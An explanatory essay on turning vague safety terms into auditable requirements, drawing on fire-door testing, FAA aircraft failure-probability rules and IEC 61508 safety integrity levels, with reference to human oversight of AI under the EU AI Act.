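# How vague safety terms become auditable requirements, and what this means for human oversight of AI

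## What makes a safety requirement auditable

Safety laws often use open terms, such as "adequate" protection or "effective" supervision, which nobody can check until someone decides what counts. Lawmakers often choose these terms on purpose, because they cannot foresee every product and do not want to rewrite the law whenever technology changes. But open terms make both compliance and inspection harder, because two competent inspectors can look at the same machine and reasonably disagree about whether it is "adequate".

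A safety requirement is auditable if its wording is precise enough that independent assessors, given the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. Engineers and regulators have spent decades turning vague terms into auditable requirements for aircraft, chemical plants and reactors, with mixed success. Governments now face the same task with artificial intelligence, where laws and policies call for "human oversight", meaning that people watch an AI system in use and can disregard, correct or stop it. A laboratory can test a fire door by putting it in a furnace and timing how long it holds, but it is much less clear how to test whether a person will notice a bad output, understand it and step in, or how far the older methods help.

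### Laws, regulations, standards and guidance

A legislature passes laws, which usually set broad aims and let a minister or agency fill in the detail through regulations. Laws and regulations are both binding. In the European Union, however, a "Regulation", such as the AI Act, is itself a law that binds directly in every member state. Committees of experts write technical standards under a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC (2021) note in their joint drafting rules that a standard obliges nobody by itself; the obligation comes from a law or contract that refers to it. Guidance is a government's or regulator's advice on how to meet the rules.

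English fire safety has all of these layers. The Building Act 1984 lets ministers make building regulations, and the Building Regulations 2010 contain the fire requirements. Ministers approve "practical guidance" on meeting those requirements. This guidance, HM Government's *Approved Document B* (2019), relies on British and European test standards. Building control bodies check the building work, and laboratories test the products.

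Following such guidance is a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts as showing that someone has met a rule, usually without ruling out other methods. According to HM Government's *Text of AD B volume 1* (2026), a consultation version of the same document, a builder who follows the guidance will "probably" satisfy the regulations. A builder may use another method if the overall level of safety is no lower, but must then demonstrate compliance.

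The verb in a standard's provision shows whether the provision is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a company that deviates from it cannot claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as national conditions or laws of nature. An auditor checking conformity therefore looks for the "shall" sentences and has no grounds to fail a company for ignoring a "should". However, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warn that judges could still expect a company to have known and followed the non-binding text.

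### Five steps, and a fire door

ISO and IEC define a requirement as something that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria". They ban subjective phrases such as "of adequate strength" from their standards, which would also rule out a requirement that a door "adequately resist fire". English building rules start from an aim that is about as open, "sufficient fire separation" within and between buildings. Turning that aim into something an inspector can check takes five steps.

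1. **Define the term.** HM Government break fire resistance into resistance to collapse, resistance to fire penetration (integrity) and resistance to the transfer of excessive heat (insulation). For doors the guidance figure is for integrity, with a limit on smoke leakage in many positions.
2. **Sort situations into classes.** Doors fall into classes by position: in a wall between two buildings, say, or between a flat and a shared corridor.
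3. **Set a criterion for each class.** A criterion is a stated condition for passing or failing. A door between buildings needs at least 60 minutes, a door between a flat and a shared space 30, and a door around the protected entrance hall inside a flat 20.
4. **Name the accepted evidence.** The main route is a furnace test under the European standard EN 1634-1, followed by a formal classification. An expert assessment can replace a specific test, but only where enough relevant test evidence already exists.
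5. **Have someone independent check it.** The guidance treats laboratories with accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service for the relevant test as competent to do this.

Setting the required minutes still takes judgement. They depend on assumptions about how severe a fire would be and what would happen if part of the building failed, and the guidance estimates severity "in very broad terms" from the building's use. But someone has already made and published that judgement, so inspectors do not have to make it again at each door.

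The furnace test removes most of the remaining discretion because every laboratory aims for the same furnace temperatures. RISE, a Swedish research institute that runs these tests, places the door and its surrounding construction on a vertical furnace and heats it along a fixed curve. In degrees Celsius, with *t* in minutes, the curve is 20 + 345 log₁₀(8*t* + 1), which gives about 740 °C after 15 minutes and 840 °C after 30.

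Fardell (2018), in *Fire Resistance test in accordance with EN1634-1:2014*, reported one such test at the British laboratory BRE Global. Integrity fails under any of these conditions:

- flames last at least 10 seconds on the side away from the fire
- a cotton pad close to the door ignites or glows
- a 25 mm gauge fits through a gap into the furnace, or a 6 mm gauge fits through and slides 150 mm along it (the gap under the door is exempt from the 6 mm check).

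Insulation fails when the far side warms by more than 140 °C on average or 180 °C at any measuring point, with a looser limit of 360 °C for the frame. It also fails whenever integrity fails. With these criteria, nobody had to decide whether the door was "adequate". It lost its insulation rating after 10 minutes. At 15 minutes, sustained flames appeared at the top of its glazed panel, and the glass fell out a minute later.

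Classification then rounds the time down. *BS EN 1634*, a page by the hardware maker HOPPE, gives the example of a door that lasts 36 minutes, which is classed as E30, and one that lasts 67 minutes, which is classed as E60. A 15-minute door does not meet even the 20-minute requirement for the entrance hall inside a flat.

A month after that test, the housing secretary told Parliament in *Update on Grenfell Tower fire* (Javid, 2018) that police had tested a door from Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. Initial inspections suggested that the door was designed to resist fire for 30 minutes, but it failed after about 15. Fardell does not record where the BRE door came from, so it is unclear whether the two results concern the same door. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2018) described the 30 minutes as "required by building regulations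 guidance". Strictly, guidance does not require anything, but a number in guidance can easily come to be treated as a rule.

### Four kinds of requirement

The furnace time requirement applies to a result. Requirements can also apply to a design feature, a process or a document, and an auditor learns something different from each.

| Requirement on | Fire-door example | What an auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
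|---|---|---|---|
| A result | 30 minutes' integrity in the furnace | This specimen lasted 30 minutes under test conditions | How other specimens, or other fires, would turn out |
| A design feature | Hinge materials with a melting point of at least 800 °C | The hinges have the feature | Whether the whole door holds back a fire |
| A process | A factory follows a fixed production method | Staff followed the method when the auditor looked | Whether the method produces good doors |
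| A document | The builder gives the owner fire safety information | The owner received it and it covers the right topics | Whether it is accurate and anyone uses it |

ISO/IEC tell committees to specify results rather than design details where possible. In their example, a committee could require that a table have four wooden legs, or that it stay stable and strong under specified conditions. The second option leaves designers free to find a better answer, but testing results can be slow and expensive. Committees also may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. This restriction matters a good deal for failures too rare to show up in a test.

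Process checks can cover some of what a test result leaves out. BRE had no drawings of its door and played no part in choosing the specimen, and Fardell's results relate only to that specimen. Small differences in fixings or gaps can change a door's rating significantly. Applus+, a testing company, therefore sends technicians to the factory to collect samples and verify materials and production methods. This gives a buyer some reason to think the doors on sale resemble the one tested.

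A process requirement is weaker without a criterion to back it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, would require AI companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In effect, this leaves the third step to the companies the standard would regulate. An auditor could confirm that a company had set criteria and applied them, but two companies could pick very different levels of risk and both pass.

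The draft's approach can reasonably be defended, because AI systems vary so much that a single level of risk might suit hardly any of them. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, accepts that standards cannot prescribe risk measures for every system. It still calls for explicit requirements on outcomes as well as processes, and for testing against suitable metrics and thresholds. The draft's approach could meet those requirements, but only if auditors can challenge a badly chosen threshold as well as a missing one.

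### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. CEN-CENELEC define it as confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence", which can come from inspections, tests, calculations or document reviews. Validation means checking that a system that meets its requirements also does what people need in real use.

The furnace test verifies that the door meets its 30-minute requirement. Validation asks whether that gives people enough time to escape a burning block of flats, which the furnace test cannot show. HM Government warns that the minutes in a standard test "should not be confused with real time", and that such tests do not directly measure fire hazard. A real fire may grow faster or slower than the test's temperature curve.

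A fire door also has to be shut to work. BRE latched its specimen before lighting the furnace, but in real buildings people prop doors open on hot days or remove closers that slam. The door then lets smoke through, even though it is still certified. The guidance addresses part of this problem through design, by recommending self-closing devices on most fire doors and signs on many of them. For the rest, it assumes that the building is properly managed, and it adds that a design which relies on an "unrealistic or unsustainable" management regime does not meet the regulations. Open terms therefore return where safety depends on what people do, which suggests that a requirement about people from the start, such as human oversight of AI, may be hard to make auditable.

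Validation needs evidence from use, such as fire records, evacuation drills or surveys of doors in occupied buildings. Javid used such evidence when he reassured Parliament that, in data from 2009 to 2017, fires generally did not spread beyond the room where they began. These figures are useful for assessing buildings as a whole, but they provide very little information about one model of door and become available years after people have installed it.

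### How committees agree, and what their agreement is worth in law

In the ISO/IEC (2026) procedure, a group of experts first writes a working draft. A committee draft then goes to the national standards bodies, normally for eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. Drafting continues until the chair judges that there is consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they may proceed if they fail.

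The national bodies then vote on the draft over twelve weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against that lack technical comments. If only participating members vote, the second condition is stricter. A vote of 21 to 9 meets the first condition but fails the second, because 30% of the votes are against. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. One that needs technical changes goes to another vote, either as a revised draft or as a final draft, on which national bodies have six weeks to vote.

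These votes measure agreement, which is some evidence of quality but does not prove that a threshold is right. They may also favour process requirements, since a committee that cannot agree on a number can often agree to let each company choose its own. For AI, even agreeing on what to standardise has been slow. The Joint Research Centre reported that disputes over new work items and their scope had caused delays.

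CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, have their own rules with a similar enquiry stage, and they can adopt international standards in full. Some of their standards, called harmonised standards, have a special legal role. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies write it while Commission representatives observe and advise. The Commission then reviews the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, and public authorities that doubt this have the burden of disproving it.

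A company that satisfies a vague clause in a harmonised standard therefore still gets the presumption of conformity, and the regulator has to argue against it. For this reason, the Joint Research Centre holds that a document containing only guidance cannot support the presumption, and that requirements should be clear and verifiable. For human oversight, it expects standards to cover how providers choose oversight measures and how they test whether those measures work, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. It also expects rules for assessors, who may be outsiders or the provider's own staff, although using the provider's own staff completes the fifth step only partly at best.

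Regulators, courts, companies and diplomats have had to give vague terms a working meaning, from "extremely improbable" in aviation to "human control" in weapons policy. For each term, we can ask which of the five steps someone took and which everyone skipped.

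## How aviation turned "extremely improbable" into a number

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the airworthiness rules for large passenger aircraft. Section 25.1309 of those rules requires any system failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". On its own, the phrase is open to interpretation, much like "sufficient fire separation", but the FAA has set a figure of about one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for roughly 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

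Only the words "extremely improbable" are binding. The number appears in an advisory circular, currently the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as one means of compliance.

### From single faults to probabilities

Early airworthiness rules often prescribed design details. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that called for guards on chain sprockets so that it would be "impossible for the chain to jam". A rule like this ties designers to one solution and deals with only one part at a time. Treating parts separately made sense before the 1950s, when most systems were self-contained and the failure of one rarely affected another.

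For years the FAA judged aircraft systems by a "single fault" test, which checked that an aircraft would still be safe if one thing broke. The FAA conceded in its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982), that the name was a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and faults that followed from the first one. Aircraft were meanwhile becoming harder to analyse. Vincent cites the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, which had so many connections and dependencies that nobody could tell they were safe just by looking at the design. In 1970 the FAA changed its rules to require manufacturers to consider multiple faults, including faults in separate systems that would endanger the aircraft if they failed together.

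Any aircraft will crash if enough things break at once, so a rule that covers multiple faults, unlike the single-fault test, has to establish which combinations matter. The 1970 rule did this with two probability terms, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal to amend section 25.1309. A "failure condition", the state that one or more failures leave the aircraft in, had to be "extremely improbable" if it would prevent safe flight and landing, and "improbable" if it would only make it harder for the aircraft or crew to cope. The rule gave no figure for either term.

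Probability words had been in the rules for some time by then. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that followed the proposal, traces "extremely remote" back to November 1945 and explains that it used to mean what "extremely improbable" means now. Since 2024, an "extremely remote failure condition" has been a less demanding class, with a probability limit a hundred times higher than the one for "extremely improbable". Two older sections, one of them on thrust reversers, still use "extremely remote" in the old sense, so an engineer has to know how old a section is to tell which meaning applies.

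### Where 10⁻⁹ came from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. According to the history in the FAA's 2024 circular, the British Civil Aviation Authority derived it roughly as follows.

| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour (one per million hours) | The accident record, rounded |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | One tenth | A rough estimate |
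| Limit for all catastrophic system failures together | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | A policy choice, using the two figures above |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions on an aircraft | 100 | An assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Equal division, for convenience |

The Concorde standard stopped at the third row. It had numbers for lesser failures but none for an individual catastrophic one, because a sound design was not supposed to let any single failure cause a catastrophe. The total probability of all catastrophic conditions still had to stay below 10⁻⁷. Checking that total meant analysing every such hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the authority found "onerous and somewhat impractical". In the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which extended the Concorde approach to other aircraft, the authority assumed at most a hundred catastrophic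 conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ total.

Only the top of the table rests on much data, and accounts differ even there. Vincent starts from a 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours. A tenth of that is four per ten million, so in his account 10⁻⁷ was a target well below the existing rate, chosen to make flying safer. In the FAA's account, 10⁻⁷ matched the existing rate. Rounding to powers of ten hides most of the numerical gap, but the accounts still differ on whether the limit was meant to improve safety or to stop it getting worse.

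The figure of one hundred conditions is a convention. If the authority had assumed ten, the limit for each would have been 10⁻⁸. A design with 200 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the actual limit, would have a total of 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the original target, even though every condition would pass. But the convention made the work divisible, so a team responsible for the brakes could check its own failure conditions without waiting for other teams' calculations.

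### Numbers for inspectors

The FAA adopted the British figure in 1982. It said it wanted to "minimize differences in the interpretation" of the probability words, which is close to the definition of an auditable requirement. The FAA put "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour and "improbable" at about 10⁻⁵ or less. Manufacturers had to agree with officials on a suitable level within the ten-thousandfold range between the two, depending on how serious the failure was.

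Later versions divided that range. In 1988 the FAA aligned its guidance with that of the European authorities, who had kept a separate British class called "hazardous". The FAA only implied a similar class until the 2024 rule added it in full. The FAA now recognises four classes of failure that affect safety and a fifth for failures that don't, which has no limit on probability.

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability | Limit per flight hour (on the order of) |
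|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss | Distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number | Too overloaded or distressed to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

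To use the table, a manufacturer first considers what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or malfunctioned, and assigns a severity class. The two most severe classes usually require a detailed analysis. Engineers often draw a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event, such as a thrust reverser opening in flight, and works down to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of the failures within each combination, then add the results. This gives an average probability per flight hour, in effect the number of occurrences they predict over the life of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours flown. The FAA then decides whether to accept the analysis.

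This covers all five steps that made the fire door checkable, and the numbers leave less room for argument, though still some. The FAA accepts that "on the order of" can stretch the catastrophic limit by a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ may pass. It also publishes standard probabilities for events such as strong crosswinds or cargo fires, which engineers can use without further justification. For a flight condition that calls for a stall warning, it lists two: 10⁻² per flight from earlier service observations and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a later Dutch study. The first is 2,500 times the second, so the choice between them could decide whether a stall warning system passes.

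A bigger gap lies in the severity classes, since putting numbers on probability has moved some of the vagueness into the words about harm. A failure is catastrophic if it causes "multiple" deaths, which the FAA defines as two or more, and hazardous if it causes serious or fatal injuries to a "relatively small number" of people. In 2022 the FAA proposed that a small number should mean one. Manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive, while Canada's regulator wanted any death at all to count as catastrophic. The FAA dropped the proposal and left "small number" undefined. It noted that manufacturers had always interpreted the term differently depending on the size of the aircraft and fleet, and said it would continue to accept this. A failure likely to kill two people could therefore arguably belong to either class, and the allowed probabilities for the two classes differ by a factor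 of a hundred.

### Why meeting the number is not enough

The FAA also defines each probability class in words. An extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. This definition fits the number well for a small fleet, but may not fit it for a large one. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 300 million hours in all. A failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would then have an expected count of 0.3 and about a one-in-four chance of happening at least once, which is hard to reconcile with the definition in words.

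Where the number conflicts with the words "extremely improbable", the words take priority. The FAA says that reaching 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient "if relevant experience indicates the failure condition can occur". It does not usually accept a calculation alone as proof that something is extremely improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain. It also expects engineering judgement and a justification for every assumption and data source.

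Aviation rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and this requirement does not depend on the number. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and make sure that the aircraft survives. A manufacturer cannot meet the requirement by calculating that a part will fail only once in a trillion hours. The case for such a strict rule is that nobody can observe a rate that low, so the estimate depends entirely on a model. If the model is wrong and the part fails, only an independent backup can prevent a crash.

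The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two computers share a power supply, their failures may therefore count as one. In 1982 the FAA reported that mistakes about independence were the most common difficulty in the calculations it received. Engineers multiplied the probabilities of two failures, which is valid only if neither failure makes the other more likely and nothing can cause both. For example, if two channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵, multiplying gives 10⁻¹⁰ for losing both. But if a power fault with probability 10⁻⁷ can knock out both at once, the true probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher.

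Not every manufacturer likes this approach. The 2024 rule also has a new section on systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus and Bombardier asked the FAA to exclude single failures from that section if a manufacturer had shown them to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported including them. The FAA included them because it said excluding them would reduce safety, even though the matching European rule does not mention single failures.

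The single-failure rule is in some ways easier for an inspector to apply than the number, because the inspector can go through a design part by part and ask what happens when each one breaks, without any failure-rate data. The rule has an exception for failures that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" will not happen, which is an open term. The FAA limits this exception by not allowing manufacturers to argue for it with probability calculations.

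### A design that meets the number and still fails

In 1991 a Boeing 767 of the Austrian airline Lauda Air took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser. This fault and a short circuit together opened the reverser in flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 223 people. The FAA used the accident to argue that its rules did too little about hidden failures, which can persist for many flights until a second failure turns them into a disaster. The FAA also found several less serious cases in its service reports, such as a faulty fire-extinguisher switch that would have mattered only if an engine had caught fire.

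A fleet-wide average can hide this danger because it combines many healthy aircraft with a few that are one failure away from a crash. The FAA therefore distinguishes average risk from "specific risk", the risk on a particular flight given that aircraft's condition. The 2024 rule sets two extra limits for pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must be at most 1/1000. Once it has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Before relying on these limits, the manufacturer must show that adding more protection would be impractical.

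The FAA works through an example for an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. Two of its pairs show how the limits operate.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hidden failure is present | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Rate of the second failure, per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Combined probability, per flight | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | None for a single pair |
| Result | Fails on the hidden failure | Fails on the second failure | |

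In the first pair, the hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 × 10⁻³ by the end of that period. The second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight. The chance of both is therefore 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the catastrophic limit. The pair still breaks the rule, because the hidden failure is four times as likely as allowed. Checking for it every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce its probability to the allowed level.

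The second pair is half as likely as the first, and it breaks the new limits for the opposite reason. Its hidden failure is rare, but once it has happened, the aircraft depends on a part that fails too often. The probabilities of all seven combinations in the example add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so the design as a whole meets the 10⁻⁹ limit even though three of the combinations break the new limits.

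The FAA originally wanted to apply the 1/1000 limit more widely, to almost any hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The equipment maker Garmin objected that this would be burdensome where three or four other things also had to go wrong. The FAA agreed to require the limit only for pairs of failures and to offer it elsewhere as one means of compliance. The rule came 33 years after the Lauda Air crash, though the FAA had already applied most of the proposed criteria to individual projects for about the last 15 of those years.

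The new circular has its own flaw, in the formula for averaging hidden failures over many flights. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned critique on a personal website, says engineers cannot follow the formula as printed, and the circular's text confirms this. The instructions are to find the probability for each flight, add these up and divide by the number of flights, but the formula underneath divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. For the hidden failure in the first pair, the instructions give an average of about 2 × 10⁻³ over the 400 flights between checks. The formula gives 10⁻⁵ if the engineer picks the last flight, which is 200 times lower. Manufacturers can propose a different method, and the FAA's own 2022 draft had a workable version, but two assessors who relied on the published page could reach different verdicts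 from the same data.

### Where the FAA gives no number

The FAA intends its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards. These are mainly random failures, which come from wear or chance and happen at a rate engineers can estimate from data. Several important hazards do not fit this description, and the FAA has had to find another kind of requirement for each.

Software fails because of mistakes in specifying or writing it, not because it wears out, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. In 1982 the FAA said that neither it nor the industry had a valid way to calculate the probability of such mistakes, and it pointed manufacturers to DO-178, an industry standard for software development. The 2024 circular still takes this approach, with stricter development procedures where a failure would do more harm. Because these requirements apply to the development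 process, an auditor cannot derive a failure rate from them.

The FAA also excludes jammed flight controls from the probability rules and applies separate requirements, because it considers the probability of a jam impractical to estimate. Similarly, it requires specific design features or reliability tests for evacuation slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for it to define suitable scenarios for an analysis.

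Errors by pilots and mechanics have no assigned probability either. In 1982 the FAA considered a numerical estimate of human error inappropriate for design analysis, and in 2024 it still did not consider one feasible. If a design relies on the crew to deal with a failure, the manufacturer must check that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Specialists review this, sometimes with simulator or flight tests. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an analysis that gives a hydraulic valve a numerical failure rate can simply assume that the crew will respond correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later called that assumption into question.

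### Can anyone verify one in a billion?

John Downer, who studies technological risk, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can verify figures like 10⁻⁹, even for hardware. No test programme could run long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers infer it from shorter tests and models. Those inferences depend on judgements about whether the tests resemble real flight, whether the models include every important way to fail, and whether backup parts fail independently. Engineers can make these judgements carefully and still get one wrong. Downer calls a resulting accident a "rational accident" because people had good reasons for the belief that led to it.

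Downer argues that airliners are nevertheless so reliable because the industry has learned from long experience with stable designs. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new aircraft has much in common with older ones that have flown for many millions of hours. Investigators study accidents and near misses closely, and manufacturers correct the problems they find. On his view, people credit the calculations for reliability that really comes from this experience, and an industry that copied the calculations without the experience would not be justified in having the same confidence.

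The FAA's own documents support much of this. The FAA says that data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. For simple, conventional systems, it may accept a good service record and engineering judgement without any calculation. In 1982 it said that manufacturers normally needed a numerical analysis of critical systems only where a design differed significantly from existing ones. The numbers therefore matter most for new designs, where there is the least experience to base them on. After a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston airport in January 2013, for example, American accident investigators asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

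The FAA's main defence is that critics expect the wrong thing from the number. It describes the values as guidelines that help officials judge a design, not as "accident-rate goals or expectations". Meeting them gives some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. This fairly answers anyone who reads 10⁻⁹ as a forecast. The calculation can still be useful if the final figure is wrong, because it makes engineers list the ways a system can fail, state their assumptions and compare designs on the same basis. In the hidden-failure example, its most useful result is that mechanics should check one part four times as often.

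However, the defence does not show that the number is right. The FAA justifies keeping the Concorde values by saying that the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable", an argument from experience much like Downer's. It also credits the whole approach, including fail-safe design and engineering judgement, so the safety record cannot show how much the number contributed.

Vincent thinks the method has been successful, but he points out that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain true over an aircraft's life. Engineers may revisit them after an accident or incident, but he would like engineers to test them continuously, using the data that modern aircraft record. When a new system lacks enough data, the FAA asks manufacturers to take extra precautions at the start. It lets them relax these precautions, for instance by checking a part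 less often, once the aircraft has flown enough to justify the change.

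## How IEC 61508 defined safety integrity for control systems

Software was one of the hazards for which the FAA set no probability limit. Refineries, chemical plants and factories faced the same problem in the 1980s, when computers began to replace simpler devices in the systems that shut down dangerous equipment. Industry eventually adopted IEC 61508, an international standard with four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical failure target. Companies apply the levels to software as well as hardware, although they can rarely measure whether software meets the target.

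### Computers in place of relays

A process plant usually has one system to control it and another to protect people if control fails. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) described the traditional protection as mechanical devices, such as relief valves, and electrical relay trips, such as those that stop a storage tank from overfilling. Brazendale worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Companies had used computers to run refineries for years, but worries about reliability had kept them out of direct safety roles. By 1995 this was changing, and computers were handling emergency shutdowns, burner controls, and fire and gas detection. They could check critical parts far more often than a technician could.

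Relays mostly suffer random failures, so engineers can use a fault tree to combine the parts' failure rates. All software failures are systematic, meaning they come from a mistake in specification, design or programming. Replacing the software with an identical copy does not help, because the copy has the same mistake. Failure rates for the chips that software runs on are therefore little help in predicting whether the software will fail.

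Hardware can fail systematically too. At one computer-controlled chemical plant, a gas valve opened without a command from the program or an operator, and the release burst a vent line. Investigators found that someone had left out a ground connection, so one circuit card was responding to messages meant for another. The fault had been present for six years, since commissioning, before a particular combination of plant states triggered it. Failure rates for such valves or cards would not have predicted the accident.

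HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents and traced 15 of them mainly to the specification and seven to changes made after commissioning. Brazendale cautioned that the sample was too small to generalise from, though other studies of software had found a similar pattern. A system that meets a wrong specification will still pass tests against it, so in the terms used for the fire door, it passes verification but fails validation.

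### From British guidelines to an international standard

HSE published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), the guidelines introduced the "level of safety integrity", originally as an alternative to a number, because people thought software failures could not be treated as probabilities.

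Readers of the guidelines wanted a standard that would cover every industry, and the IEC began work on one under the number 1508. National committees received all seven parts of the draft in July 1995. The levels had started as an alternative to numbers, but by then each had a probability range. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) describes the standard's approach of estimating risk and reducing it to an acceptable level as new for its time. Until then, engineers had mostly tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

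Brazendale expected the final parts in 1996 and 1997, but IEC published the first edition, as IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000, and the second in April 2010. The third is nearly finished: national committees voted in spring 2025 on a draft of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), and IEC (2026) closed the final vote on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027.

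### Safety functions and safety integrity levels

A safety function is something a system does to reach or maintain a safe state when a particular hazard arises. Safety integrity is the likelihood that the system will perform that function satisfactorily when required. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The guide assigns this function safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

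An inspector could check the first part of that requirement with a ruler and a stopwatch. The second part concerns how often the interlock will fail over years of use, which a single inspection cannot show. The standard defines the four levels as follows, with each band including its lower limit but not its upper one.

| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: probability of failure on demand | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
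|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. The two columns differ by a factor of 10⁴ because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours. A function that faces one demand a year and fails 1% of the time allows one dangerous event per century, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

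Both columns cover only dangerous failures. If a safety system shuts a plant down when nothing is wrong, it has failed, but usually not dangerously. Engineers have to work out which failures are dangerous for each system, because a needless activation can be dangerous too, as when a fire system releases smothering gas into a crowded room.

IEC also limits what a company can claim, however good its design. The target for a single system can be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC considers the lowest that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The hourly limit matches the FAA's figure for a catastrophic failure condition.

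IEC 61508 does not specify which safety integrity level (SIL) any function needs, or how to work it out. Someone must first decide how often the accident can be tolerated, which Brazendale treated as a legal question outside the standard. In Britain, the answer depends partly on the law on tolerable risk. Auditors can use IEC 61508 to check whether a system is "dependable enough" only after a company, regulator or industry committee has decided what level of dependability is enough.

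### Working out a SIL

Suppose a storage tank's control system would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the company has decided that one accident in 5,000 years, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, is tolerable. The protection system has to catch nearly all the overfills:

- hazard rate: 0.1 per year
- tolerable accident rate: 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year
- highest acceptable probability of failure on demand: 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

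The 1995 draft also set once in ten years as the best figure a company could claim for an ordinary control system, unless the company had developed that system under the standard too.

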